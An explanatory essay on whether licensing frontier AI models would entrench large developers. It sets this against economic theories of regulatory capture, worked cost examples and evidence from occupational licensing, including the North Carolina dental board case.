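# Regulatory capture and compliance costs in technology licensing, from the professions and utilities to AI models

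## What licensing is and what the dispute over AI licensing is about

A licence is permission that a person or firm needs to do something lawfully, and that an authority can refuse or withdraw. Governments license doctors, pilots, banks and nuclear power stations, usually because customers cannot judge the danger themselves or because an accident would hurt other people. Licensing also limits who may compete, which has often benefited firms that already hold licences.

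Since 2023 legislators and researchers have argued over whether a company should need a licence to train or release the most powerful AI models. Critics expect such a rule to protect the largest developers from competition, much as licensing protected doctors, airlines and telephone companies. Supporters answer that it would apply only above a compute threshold, such as 10^26 training operations, which is far more than start-ups and universities use.

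### From registration to licence

People in this debate use "licensing" loosely, so it helps to sort the regulatory tools by what the authority can refuse. The National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022) does this for the professions. Under licensing, only licence holders may use the title or do the work. Certification protects only the title, and registration is required to practise but protects no title. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, draws a similar line for AI. It describes registration as close to a formality that lets government know who is doing what, while licensing involves real review before anyone may start.

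| Tool | What the authority can refuse | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duty | Nothing in advance, though it can fine a firm for silence or falsehood | A petrol station posting its prices |
| Registration | An incomplete filing | A shopkeeper giving the state the business's name and address |
| Certification | Use of a title | A mechanic who may repair cars without a certificate but may not claim to hold one |
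| Audit | A clean report | The yearly check of a listed company's accounts |
| Pre-market approval | Sale of a particular product | A new vaccine |
| Licence | The right to do the thing at all | Driving a car |

Pre-market approval is really a licence attached to a product. Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?*, define "approval regulation" as a required minimum of experiments combined with a government licence that depends on them. (They doubt that a simple copy of the drug regulator's system would suit frontier AI.)

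The names of these regulatory tools don't reliably show how they work. A "registered nurse" is in fact licensed, as the Minnesota Legislative Reference Library points out, and the US Environmental Protection Agency "registers" a pesticide only after weighing its costs and benefits. The tools also overlap. Guha and colleagues note that a disclosure duty can work as a licence, or as a ban, if complying costs so much that few firms can afford it. A law forbidding release until an outside auditor is satisfied would also be a licence, whatever its title, because a firm that failed to satisfy the auditor could not go ahead.

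The milder tools can also harm competition. Guha and colleagues cite a study of petrol stations in which compulsory price disclosure weakened competition, especially in poorer areas, because operators could coordinate more easily once they saw each other's prices.

Current AI laws are mostly at the milder end. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, though the thresholds differ by state, and Illinois also requires independent audits. The European Union's AI Act requires systems used in sensitive areas such as law enforcement to be registered in a database. None of these laws requires a licence to train or release a general-purpose model. The closest existing equivalent to an AI licence is probably the US Food and Drug Administration's approval of AI medical devices, which covered more than 500 devices by October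 2022. But the agency approves a device for a stated use, and a general-purpose model has no single use to test it on. This is one of Guha and colleagues' main reasons for doubting that the method would work for such models.

The dispute is about proposals, which differ in what they would license. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked Congress in 2023 for an agency that could grant and withdraw licences for AI above a certain scale of capabilities, as Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* recounts. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licences for deploying advanced general-purpose models and models in high-risk uses. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham proposed to license companies, and only "dominant" platforms with enough users and sales. Guha and colleagues object that a test based on existing market power would have missed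 OpenAI, which was fairly obscure before it released ChatGPT.

### Capture, and gains that need no capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry steers regulations or their enforcement toward its own interests and away from the public's.

Regulatory capture can produce rules that keep rivals out or enforcement that goes easy on existing firms. Guha and colleagues cite research linking lobbying by physicians' groups to a higher probability that a state licenses health occupations. In a case of lax enforcement, managers at the Federal Aviation Administration let Southwest Airlines fly 46 aircraft that were overdue for safety inspections in 2006 and 2007. Rules that exclude rivals may be very strict, and they hurt would-be competitors and their customers. Lax enforcement hurts the people the rules should protect, and may not harm rivals at all. An industry could have both strict entry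 rules and lax enforcement.

Large firms can also gain from a rule that officials wrote in good faith, without influence from lobbyists. If complying with the rule costs every firm the same amount, it burdens small firms more than large ones.

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, described roughly this effect at a U.S. Senate hearing on 10 April 2018. Senator Dan Sullivan of Alaska had suggested that regulation can cement a dominant company's position. He said the Dodd-Frank banking law, for example, had ended up empowering the big banks it was supposed to restrain. Zuckerberg replied, according to the hearing record, that complying with added rules is something "a larger company like ours inherently just has the resources to go do", and that a smaller company getting started might find it harder. He denied that Facebook would try to use regulation to lock in an advantage.

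The remark is weak evidence. The senator had suggested the idea, Zuckerberg offered no figures, and his company, which faced new privacy rules, had its own reasons to emphasize their drawbacks. Still, the mechanism he described is plausible, and it does not depend on anyone having bad intentions.

### The critics' case

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan set out the case against AI licensing in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published on 10 June 2023 in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, now called AI as Normal Technology. The essay has two parts, one on feasibility and one on effectiveness.

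The feasibility argument is that malicious developers would ignore the licensing requirement. Governments could monitor data centres for large training runs, but the cost of reaching any given level of ability keeps falling, so the surveillance would have to grow more intrusive every year. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image classifier to the same performance fell by a factor of 44. Falcon, then among the most capable open language models, took 384 Nvidia chips and 60 days to train. At the cloud prices Kapoor and Narayanan give, $1.44 to $4.10 per chip-hour, that comes to about $0.8 million to $2.3 million. Their own estimate, under $1 million, uses the low end of those prices. They accept that requiring licences only for models above a compute threshold may be more feasible, but think this would delay the problem by a few years at most.

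The other argument is about concentration. If only a handful of companies are allowed to build the best models, thousands of applications will share the same security flaws, and a job applicant rejected by one employer's software may find that every employer uses the same software. The few providers would also gain influence over what counts as acceptable speech and over users' opinions. Regulatory capture is the fifth risk on their list. They consider the lobbying for licences a form of capture, and expect that if it succeeded, the companies could dismiss critics as outsiders who lack expertise. This worry differs somewhat from those about closed markets or lax inspectors because it concerns whom governments listen to when they make policy.

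The essay argues both that a licence would close the market and that nobody could enforce it. These claims are hard to reconcile, because an unenforceable licence cannot close a market. Both could hold if the licence binds law-abiding start-ups, which have investors and cloud contracts to lose, but misses the people it is meant to stop. The licence would then restrict competition without preventing harm, and the essay seems strongest when read this way. But this reading requires enforcement good enough to deter honest rivals and poor enough to let dangerous ones through. How likely that is depends on how many firms can afford a training run above the threshold.

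Most of the harms that Kapoor and Narayanan list come from market concentration, whatever its cause, and they say that a few companies already stood to profit most. These harms count against licensing only to the extent that it makes the market more concentrated than the price of chips and data centres would anyway.

### The supporters' case, and what it concedes

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) was the fullest early statement on the other side. Its 24 authors included academics, policy researchers, and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, companies that such a regime might license. Not every author endorsed every claim.

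Their argument starts from three features of the most advanced models. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse after release, and models spread quickly. One of their examples is Meta's LLaMA, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) the company shared with approved researchers in February 2023. Within a week, people had posted them on public websites. A licence lets the authority check beforehand, while a fine punishes a breach after it has happened, which is of limited use when nobody can recall the model.

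Anderljung and colleagues consider licences at two stages. A deployment licence would resemble drug approval, with the developer showing that it has met safety standards before releasing the model widely. A development licence would be required before training and could call for a risk assessment and protection against theft. They consider this second licence because a model may be stolen before release, and because companies use models internally well before the public sees them. They admit that approval at the development stage is less common in other industries, though the United States requires special certificates for testing experimental aircraft, and requires most people who handle certain dangerous pathogens to register and undergo inspections.

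Anderljung and colleagues thought that licensing the AI systems of 2023 could impose burdens out of proportion to the risk. They proposed licensing only for models that might cause large-scale harm, and only where other approaches looked inadequate. To find such models, they suggested starting with those that take a very large amount of computing to train.

They also concede many of the critics' points. A regulator without enough expertise depends on the industry for information, which they say raises the risk of capture. Even an expert regulator can increase the power of incumbents, and they want lawmakers to design the system to actively counter this. Early rules may entrench a poor understanding of the technology, and heavy ones may hold back safety research. To reduce the risk of capture, they suggest bringing many interest groups into rulemaking, using independent experts, rotating officials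 between roles, and making regulators wait before they take jobs with the firms they oversaw. They also suggest subsidies for smaller developers.

Most of these remedies target the relationship between officials and companies, and so captured rulemaking and soft enforcement. Only the subsidies and the general advice to keep burdens low for developers with fewer resources address the advantage that large firms get even from rules made without capture. Smaller developers would therefore have to rely mainly on the threshold to exempt them from licensing, and Guha and colleagues doubt that it will stay where lawmakers set it. As smaller models come to match larger ones, regulators may have to keep lowering the threshold, which would bring more developers under the rules each time.

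### Three meanings of "the largest pay most"

Both sides make claims about who bears the cost, but they often mean different quantities. "The largest developers pay most" can mean that they spend the most dollars on compliance, that compliance takes the largest share of their revenue or spending, or that their competitive position weakens the most relative to rivals. One of these can be true while the others are false.

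Suppose two firms sell similar AI services. Firm A has revenue of $10 billion a year and firm B has $100 million. A licence costs each firm a fixed $5 million a year in staff, tests and paperwork, plus 0.1 percent of revenue. Firm A pays $15 million, about three times firm B's $5.1 million. But firm A pays only 0.15 percent of its revenue, while firm B pays 5.1 percent, a share 34 times as large.

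The licence puts B at a competitive disadvantage, because B must raise its prices by about 5 percent or absorb the loss, while the licence has little effect on A. If B gives up and A takes over its $100 million of sales at a profit margin of 20 percent, A earns an extra $20 million a year. That is more than its compliance bill of $15 million, so A comes out ahead even though it pays the most. Nearly all of this advantage comes from the $5 million fixed cost. If the licence cost only the 0.1 percent, both firms would carry the same relative burden and neither would gain on the other.

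An exemption changes the result, as supporters say it would. If the rule exempts every firm with revenue under $500 million, B pays nothing. A then bears the larger cost, both in dollars and as a share of revenue, and its competitive position weakens slightly relative to B's.

That lasts until B reaches $500 million in revenue, when it owes $5.5 million, or 1.1 percent of revenue, about seven times A's share. B may pay, stay just under the threshold, or sell itself to A. The exemption has protected small firms but created an obstacle to growth for the one firm that might have challenged A. Whether the obstacle is large enough to matter is an empirical question, and 1.1 percent may well be trivial compared with what an AI company spends on computing. Delay could matter more than the cost. If a licence takes six months to obtain, A can keep selling last year's model while it waits, but a company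 with a single product has nothing to sell in the meantime.

The largest firm can also lose market position. If the authority delays A's best model for a year while an exempt or foreign rival releases one nearly as good, A may lose far more than it ever spends on compliance.

Dollar amounts are the easiest of these quantities to find but the least useful for judging the critics' complaint, which is about competitive position. Competitive position is the hardest to measure directly, so economists mostly infer it from prices, profits, and which firms enter or leave a market. To do that, they need a theory of how a regulated firm could gain from a rule that costs it money.

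## Economic theories of why regulated firms gain from licensing

The best-known theory is that of the Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation and officials run it mainly for the industry's benefit. Economists had mostly treated regulation as a government remedy for market failure. Stigler acknowledged that some rules plainly hurt the industry they cover, such as heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, but he considered them exceptional.

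### What an industry wants from the state

Governments, unlike firms, can lawfully tax people and forbid them to trade. Stigler listed four ways an industry might want to use this power. It can ask the state to pay it a cash subsidy or to keep out new competitors. It can ask for help with related products, as when butter producers want the state to suppress margarine, or airlines want it to subsidise airports. It can also ask the state to fix prices, which firms struggle to do alone because each has a reason to undercut the rest.

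A cash subsidy attracts new firms, which take a share of the money. If ten firms split $100 million a year, each gets $10 million, but if ten more join them, each gets $5 million. An industry avoids this problem if the state refuses licences to newcomers. Stigler used this reasoning to explain the quotas that limited American oil imports at the time. By his figures, the quotas cost consumers at least $5 billion a year in higher prices, while the industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash. He argued that refiners still preferred quotas because they would have had to share the cash with every new refinery.

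He noted an exception, which is that an industry should prefer a cash subsidy to limits on entry where supply cannot expand much anyway. If the price of chips and data centres already keeps nearly everyone out of frontier AI training, a licence that keeps out the same people is worth little to the largest developers, and they would do better to ask for subsidised electricity.

Limiting entry may also not be enough for licensed firms to gain. Stigler pointed out that a trucking firm could add trucks under its existing licence, so licensed firms would keep competing with each other unless the state also controlled prices. A licensed AI developer could likewise add chips and take customers from other licensed developers.

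### Why a small group can outbid a large one

The oil quotas hurt far more people than they helped, so Stigler had to explain why voters tolerated them. Their cost of $5 billion a year came to about $25 for each of roughly 200 million Americans. Learning about the quotas and which candidates oppose them takes more than $25 worth of effort, and an informed voter must still choose between candidates who differ on many other issues. If 100 companies shared the industry's $2.5 billion, each would get $25 million, enough to pay for a good deal of lobbying.

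A small group is also easier to organise. Every member benefits from a successful campaign whether or not it helped to pay, so each is tempted to let others pay, and this problem tends to grow with the number of members. Politicians need votes and money, and an organised industry can supply both. A representative who refuses favours to ten industries makes ten determined opponents, while the public barely notices the few dollars it saved.

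Stigler's evidence for this theory was thin. He tested whether American states licensed an occupation earlier where it was larger and more concentrated in big cities, since both should help it to organise. More than half of his estimates were statistically insignificant. One result that fit well was that states with many livestock relative to their rural population licensed veterinarians later, perhaps because farmers were customers with enough at stake to resist. Stigler claimed only a "modicum" of additional support from his comparison of occupations. According to a later critique in ProMarket, an online magazine from the University of Chicago, much of the regulation of entry and prices he described disappeared in the 1970s and early 1980s, which is hard to explain if industries get the rules they want.

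One of Stigler's observations also complicates the critics' case against AI licensing. When the government allocated the oil quotas, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, and the largest only 3.8 percent. Small firms have votes and sympathetic legislators, so they do better in politics than their market share would suggest. Stigler expected this pattern in industries with many firms. Frontier AI has few firms, but there are many AI start-ups, and a compute threshold that exempts them looks rather like the sliding scale for refiners.

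### The regulator also wants consumers' votes

In Stigler's account, one group outbids the others for political favours. Peltzman (1976) argued in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* that a sensible regulator would never give that group everything it wanted.

Suppose a regulator sets a price p to win as much political support M as possible. Support falls when consumers pay more and rises when the industry makes more profit, π, which itself depends on the price. The best price satisfies

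−M<sub>p</sub> = M<sub>π</sub> × π<sub>p</sub>

where each subscript marks the effect of a small increase in that quantity. The left side is the support that the regulator wins from consumers by cutting the price slightly. The right side is the support it loses because the industry earns less. At the price that maximises profit, π<sub>p</sub> is zero, so a small cut costs almost no industry support and wins some from consumers.

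Suppose a monopolist has no production costs and sells 100 − p units at a price of p dollars. Its maximum profit is $2,500, at a price of $50. If a regulator sets the price at $49, profit falls by $1 and consumers gain $50.50. The regulator would leave the price at $50 only if it faced no consumer opposition at all.

Stigler noticed that outsiders get some of the benefits of regulation but treated this as a detail. Peltzman used it to predict that regulators would favour producers more in slumps and consumers more in booms. He also predicted that they would make customers who are cheap to serve subsidise those who are expensive to serve, as when rural and urban households pay the same for electricity. Regulators would also have more reason to regulate industries close to monopoly or full competition than industries in between, where the price is already near the political compromise.

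These predictions are mildly reassuring for AI. Demand is growing fast and the few frontier developers compete with one another, so Peltzman's model implies that there is less motive to regulate prices and entry, and that any regulation would favor producers less than it would in a slump. But Peltzman also noticed that new regulation had often come to fast-growing industries, including electricity and telephones in the early twentieth century and cars and drugs in the 1960s, because growth gives a regulator more to hand out.

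Peltzman's own test gave mixed results. On 29 American air routes in the late 1960s, the margin of fares over costs rose steadily with distance, as it should if the regulator was making long-haul passengers subsidise short-haul ones. By 1974 the pattern had disappeared, because the regulator had started to base fares on costs. He admitted that his model could not explain the change.

### Rules that cost a rival more

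A firm may want a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs more. Salop and Scheffman (1983) worked out when this is profitable in *Raising Rivals' Costs*. A firm that tries to ruin a competitor by selling below cost loses money at once and may never recover it. Raising the competitor's costs can be profitable immediately, even if the competitor survives, because the competitor will produce less and the market price will rise. Their example is a compulsory product standard, which may exclude rivals at almost no cost to the dominant firm.

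Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small ones. If the dominant firm keeps its output unchanged, the rule pays when the market price rises by more than its own average cost:

ΔMC / (1 + ε / ((1 − s)η)) > ΔAC

Here ΔMC is the increase in what it costs the small firms to produce one more unit, ΔAC is the increase in the dominant firm's average cost, and s is the dominant firm's market share. The elasticities ε and η measure how strongly buyers' demand and the small firms' supply respond to price. If the dominant firm has half the market and both elasticities are 1, a rule that costs the small firms $3 a unit raises the price by $1. The dominant firm profits if its own average cost rises by less than $1. If buyers can easily switch to something the rule doesn't cover, ε is very large, so the price hardly rises and the dominant firm loses its advantage.

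Much of the cost of a licence is fixed, though. An annual audit costs the same however many customers a firm serves, so it gives small firms no reason to produce less while they stay in business. *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* (Hviid and Olczak, 2015) showed that a firm can gain from an increase in everyone's fixed costs, even an equal one, if the increase drives out a rival or deters one from entering, and that the firm that gains need not be the more efficient one. The formula leaves out this gain. In it, a fixed cost raises the dominant firm's average cost but leaves ΔMC at zero, so the dominant firm appears only to lose.

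### Two firms and a fixed cost

A hypothetical example shows how narrow the conditions are. Before any compliance cost, a large firm earns $400 million a year and a small one earns $30 million. If the small firm closed, the large one would earn $450 million, because it would gain some of the small firm's customers and face less price competition.

Now a licence costs each firm a fixed amount F every year. If F is $20 million, both firms stay. The large one earns $380 million, a twentieth less than before the rule, and the small one earns $10 million, two-thirds less. If F is $40 million, the small firm closes and the large one earns $410 million, which is $10 million more than before the rule. If F is $60 million, the small firm also closes, but the large one earns $390 million, which is $10 million less than before the rule. The large firm gains only if F is between $30 million, the small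 firm's profit before the rule, and $50 million, the extra profit the large firm makes from the small one's closure before paying for the licence.

(The small firm might also hold on. Hviid and Olczak assume that a firm leaves when it cannot cover its costs, whereas investors often fund a start-up through years of losses if they expect it to grow.)

If the licence applies only to firms above a size threshold, and the small firm is below it, then with F at $40 million the large firm earns $360 million and the small one still earns $30 million. Supporters of thresholds promise this result.

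The outcome changes if the small firm has a chance to grow. Suppose it could build a larger model that would take it over the threshold and raise its profit to $60 million, after paying for the model. Competition from this model would cut the large firm's profit to $340 million. The large firm would lose more than the small one gained because its customers would pay lower prices.

| Rule | Small firm's best choice | Large firm earns | Small firm earns |
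|---|---|---|---|
| No licence | Grow | $340 million | $60 million |
| F of $20 million, above the threshold only | Grow and pay | $320 million | $40 million |
| F of $40 million, above the threshold only | Stay small | $360 million | $30 million |
| F of $40 million, for both firms | Grow and pay | $300 million | $20 million |

With a threshold and an F of $40 million, the small firm would be left with $20 million if it grew, so it stays just below the threshold and keeps its $30 million. The large firm pays the whole cost of licensing but is still $20 million better off than it would be without licensing, because its challenger has stayed small. This happens whenever F is more than the small firm would gain by growing and less than the large firm would lose from that growth.

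In the last row, both firms must pay at any size, so the small firm has no reason to stay small, and it grows. The large firm then earns $60 million less than it does when small firms are exempt, so it should favour the exemption. Other numbers would give other results, and duties that rise in several small steps would be less likely to stop a firm from growing at any one step.

### Allies and experts

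An industry that openly asks for protection from competition is unlikely to get it. Yandle's 1983 essay *Bootleggers and Baptists* describes how firms can benefit from other people's good intentions. Baptists campaigned for laws closing bars on Sundays because they objected to drinking. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, supported the same laws because the bars competed with them. The Baptists gave legislators a respectable reason to vote for the law, and they did not need to work with the bootleggers or even know about them.

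Yandle reached this view while reviewing proposed federal regulations in the 1970s. He had expected companies to welcome his efforts to remove costly rules, but some feared he might succeed. He also noticed that officials like simple, uniform rules, which are easier to enforce and leave less room for mistakes. A uniform rule often imposes a large fixed cost, so officials may favour large firms just by making their own work easier.

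Applied to AI, the story's Baptists would be safety researchers and its bootleggers the largest developers. Their shared support for a rule is a reason to look closely at who would benefit, but it doesn't settle whether the rule is worth having, because such a coalition can form behind a good rule as well as a bad one. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle called his idea "perhaps novel but crude".

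Industry can also shape a rule without lying to or paying anyone, because it knows more than the regulator. Suppose an agency has to decide which tests an AI model must pass. It needs to know which tests are feasible, how long they take and what they miss, and most of the people who know this work at the companies that run the tests. An engineer who answers honestly will describe the tests her own company uses. If the agency writes these into the rule, her company already complies, while a rival with different methods must rebuild its procedures. The rule is then close to Salop and Scheffman's standard that costs the dominant firm almost nothing.

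Officials who spend years with an industry may also come to share its outlook, which the legal scholar James Kwak calls "cultural capture". Writers on the subject often quote Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who in 1892 advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator. Olney expected the commission to take "the business and railroad view of things" as it aged. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, point out that his letter shows only what one interested observer predicted, so it is not evidence that the commission behaved that way.

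### When politicians threaten the firms

The legal scholar Fred McChesney thought that economists had overlooked half of the trade between firms and politicians. In *"Pay to Play" Politics Examined*, McChesney (2002) wrote that companies often pay to avoid a harmful law, a practice he called rent extraction. If Congress considers a tax of $1 on a six-pack of beer, brewers should be willing to pay politicians any amount up to the profit they would lose to the tax. Politicians can collect this money without passing the tax. American legislators had names for bills introduced to draw such payments, including "milker bills" and "juice bills".

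One of McChesney's cases concerned used cars. In 1975 Congress told the Federal Trade Commission to start writing rules on used-car warranties, and in 1982 it vetoed the resulting rule. According to a study cited in his earlier *Rent Extraction and Rent Creation in the Economic Theory of Regulation* (1987), 89 percent of the 251 legislators who backed the veto and ran again that year received money from the car dealers' association, averaging over $2,300. Only 22 percent of the 125 who opposed the veto received money, averaging about $1,000. This pattern is consistent with politicians withdrawing a threat in exchange for money, but also with dealers giving money to legislators who already agreed with them.

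Politicians cannot easily extract money from firms that can shrink or leave. According to the Independent Institute's review of McChesney's book, politicians gain more from offering favours when customers have few alternatives, and more from making threats when producers have few alternatives. A company that has just spent billions on data centres cannot quickly put them to another use, which would make it a good target for threats. Its lobbying on AI licences might then be mostly defensive. A developer that expects some law to pass may also support a mild licence to avoid a harsher one, even if it would prefer no law at all. Its support therefore does not show that it expects to profit from the licence.

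### What would prove capture

Each of these theories can explain almost any rule after the fact, which makes capture easy to allege. Carpenter and Moss therefore proposed a stricter definition, which the New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes in full. Anyone claiming capture must identify a public interest that the regulation should serve. They must also show that the law or its enforcement has consistently or repeatedly moved away from that interest and toward the industry's, and that this happened "by the intent and action of the industry itself".

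Few accusations of capture meet this standard. In *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, a chapter of the same book, Carpenter calls the field's standards of evidence "rather low". Researchers often treat a match between a regulator's decisions and an industry's wishes as enough evidence, although the industry and the public may sometimes want the same thing. Carpenter and Moss trace the habit to Stigler, who inferred the purpose of a regulation from its effects. They criticise the economists Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas, who found that workplace-safety and environmental rules fell harder on small firms and concluded that the rules were "predatory". They also criticise Kip Viscusi for presuming that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to a cotton-dust standard, once they had complied with it, because they valued it as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that a rule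 can last because it is popular, or because American law is hard to change.

The two-firm model shows why a firm's gain from a rule is poor evidence of capture. If F is $40 million for both firms and the small firm cannot grow, the large firm gains $10 million whether it wrote the rule or fought it.

The standard is hard to apply because it requires deciding what the public interest is. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggested inferring it from statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. This method works when an agency strays from its instructions, but it works badly if the industry shaped the statute. It cannot yet be used on AI licences that exist only as proposals.

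### When incumbents should gain

The theories point to several conditions under which a licence should leave incumbents better off, whether or not anyone has captured the regulator:

- Newcomers could enter the market if there were no licence. If other costs already keep them out, the licence adds little.
- Customers cannot easily turn to products outside the rule, such as foreign models or ones that anyone can download.
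- Most of the compliance cost is fixed, or the rule requires what incumbents already do.
- The cost is high enough to remove a rival or stop it growing, but lower than what the incumbent gains from its absence.
- The incumbents are few and organised, while the people who would pay for weaker competition are many and scattered. Large business customers or well-funded start-ups could upset this.
- The regulator depends on the industry to tell it what is feasible.

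Not all of these conditions have to hold. A fixed cost can drive out a rival even if the regulator is expert and independent. But the first two are usually necessary, because an incumbent gains nothing by excluding firms that would not have entered the market or by raising prices for customers who can go elsewhere.

Whether incumbents gain from licensing also depends on the kind of regulator. Moss and Carpenter argue that the old theory of incumbents inevitably securing barriers to entry is less and less accurate, partly because agencies that oversee a single industry have become far less common. An agency that licensed only AI developers would be a single-industry agency.

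## What studies of licensed professions found

American states have regulated professions since the 1870s through boards that each license one profession. Some occupations require a licence in some states but not others, so economists can compare those states to estimate how licensing affects pay, employment and quality.

### How practitioners came to run the boards

Colonial licensing laws generally did not stop unlicensed people from practising law or medicine. Stricter laws spread after Illinois passed its Medical Practice Act in 1877. A year later, the state's new Board of Health estimated that the act had driven at least 1,400 practitioners without medical degrees out of Illinois (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020, *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*). By the middle of the twentieth century, the states had more than 1,200 licensing statutes for at least 75 occupations, from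 physicians to embalmers (Law and Kim, 2004, *Specialization and Regulation*).

The trades were usually the main advocates of licensing laws. Law and Kim repeat a story from 1952 in which a governor asks some tradesmen whether they want a licence to protect the public or to create a monopoly, and their spokesman answers that they are "interested in a little of each."

Legislators could make a new licence more attractive to a trade by grandfathering the people already in it. An early example is a West Virginia law that required doctors to have a degree from a reputable medical college, pass an examination, or have practised in the state for ten years. Frank Dent had practised only since 1876, and the state board rejected his degree. A court fined him for practising without a licence, while doctors with ten years of practice in the state could continue without a degree. The Supreme Court upheld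 the law in *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889). The Regulatory Transparency Project's *Occupational Licensing Run Wild* recounts that the Court accepted reasonable licensing requirements in that case.

Grandfathering, which exempts existing workers from new training requirements, helps explain why trades ask for licences that leave the average worker worse off. *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022) estimates that licensing raises wages by 15 percent, but that this offsets only about 60 percent of what the required training costs a worker. At that rate, an exempt worker who already earns $50,000 would gain $7,500 a year, and only later entrants would pay for the training.

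Legislatures generally left enforcement to boards whose members came largely from the occupation. They had a good reason, since a dentist knows more about dentistry than a civil servant does, but the arrangement meant that practitioners decided who could compete with them.

### Teeth whitening in North Carolina

The best-documented example of what can follow when a profession controls its own licensing board is a dispute over teeth whitening in North Carolina. Licensed dentists elected six of the state dental board's eight members, hygienists elected one, and the governor appointed one "consumer" member. No public official could remove an elected member.

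Dentists in the state began whitening teeth in the 1990s, and by 2003 salons and mall kiosks were doing it too. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), non-dentists usually charged $100 to $150 a session, while dentists charged $300 to $700. Dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices and seldom about possible harm to customers. The board put a dentist in charge of its investigation, and neither the hygienist nor the consumer member took part. Eight of the ten people who sat on the board in this period had earned substantial fees from whitening.

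From 2006, North Carolina's dental board sent at least 47 letters telling non-dentists who whitened teeth, and manufacturers of whitening products, to stop. Many of the letters warned that unlicensed dentistry is a crime. The board also wrote to mall operators and persuaded the state's cosmetology board to warn its licence holders. Non-dentists stopped offering whitening in the state. The state's dental law did not mention whitening, which did not exist when the legislature passed the law. The board could have asked a court for an injunction or proposed a formal rule, but a judge or a state commission would have reviewed its reasoning.

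The FTC (2011) found that the board's actions had raised prices and reduced choice, and ordered the board to stop. It rejected the board's safety argument, citing ample evidence that teeth whitening by non-dentists was safe. The board replied that it was a state agency, and that antitrust law does not apply to a state's own policies.

In *North Carolina Bd. of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three that a board controlled by active members of the occupation it regulates has state-action immunity from antitrust law only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of a decision, have the power to veto or change it, and not work in the market concerned. The majority worried that people who regulate their own market may confuse their interests with the public's without noticing, though it did not accuse board members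 of bad faith.

In his dissent (reproduced on FindLaw), Justice Samuel Alito granted that the board might have been serving dentists. But he saw nothing new in this, because states had staffed medical and dental boards with practitioners from the start. He wrote that a board of accountants would be less tempted to protect dentists but would know little about dentistry. He also called the majority's test for capture "rather crude", because an industry can capture a regulator in many ways without holding seats on its board.

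The case comes closer than most to meeting the strict standard of proof that Carpenter and Moss proposed. The dental law had a stated public purpose, the board repeatedly departed from it, and the complaints show that dentists wanted it to. The case does not establish how typical the board was, though Alito's dissent makes clear that its structure was ordinary. The majority cited a 2014 article on licensing boards as cartels by the legal scholars Aaron Edlin and Rebecca Haw, now Rebecca Haw Allensworth. In her book *The Licensing Racket* (2025), Allensworth argues that boards run by practitioners tend to be strict with newcomers and lenient with licensed colleagues who harm the public. If she is right, such boards tend to combine the two forms of capture, exclusion of rivals and soft enforcement.

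### Pay and employment

Comparing licensed workers with unlicensed ones says little about what licensing does. In Kleiner and Soltas's data the licensed earn about 30 percent more, but they are also older and better educated. A simple comparison between states has a similar flaw, because wages differ between states for many reasons. Kleiner and Soltas therefore make two comparisons at once. Suppose, with invented figures, that one state licenses opticians and another does not:

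| Hourly wage | State that licenses opticians | State that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Opticians | $23 | $20 |
| Other occupations | $21 | $20 |

Suppose opticians earn $3 more in a state that licenses them than in one that doesn't, but workers in general also earn $1 more there. The remaining $2 is the estimated effect of the licence. Kleiner and Soltas make this comparison for hundreds of occupations across all the states, using a government survey of about 625,000 workers from 2015 to 2018. Nobody has a complete database of state licensing rules, so they measure policy by the share of workers in each occupation and state who report holding a licence.

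They find that fully licensing an occupation raises wages by 15 percent and hours per worker by 3 percent, cuts employment by 29 percent, and delays workers' entry into the occupation by about 1.1 years.

They then infer gains and losses from people's choices. If higher pay made up for the training, at least as many people would enter the occupation as before, so the fall in employment implies that workers lose. If customers thought the better-trained workers were worth the higher price, they would spend as much on the service as before, so the fall in total spending implies that customers lose too. By this reasoning, licensing destroys about 12 percent of the combined benefit workers and customers get from the occupation, and workers bear about 70 percent of the loss.

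Blair and Chung (2018), in *How Much of Barrier to Entry is Occupational Licensing?*, instead compared places on either side of a state border, where the licensing law changes but the local economy presumably does not. They found that licensing reduces the supply of workers by 17 to 27 percent on average. This method can overstate the effect because it counts moves across the border twice. If an optician takes a job across the border to avoid the licence, one side loses a worker and the other gains one.

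Kleiner and Soltas's wage estimate stayed between 12 and 17 percent in their main checks, but their employment estimate varied much more. It fell to about 8 percent, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when they compared only similar occupations within the same state.

Comparisons between states also have limits. Kleiner and Soltas admit that they do not entirely understand why some states license an occupation and others don't. If the reason also affects wages, as when a well-organised trade has won other favours from its legislature, the estimate would wrongly attribute the whole effect to the licence. Controlling for union membership made little difference. The method cannot cover doctors or lawyers, because every state licenses them. Extrapolating to such occupations, Kleiner and Soltas estimated that licensing raises what customers are willing to pay by about 50 percent, enough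 to make it worthwhile. This is a guess about occupations outside their data, but it weakens any claim that licensing is harmful in general.

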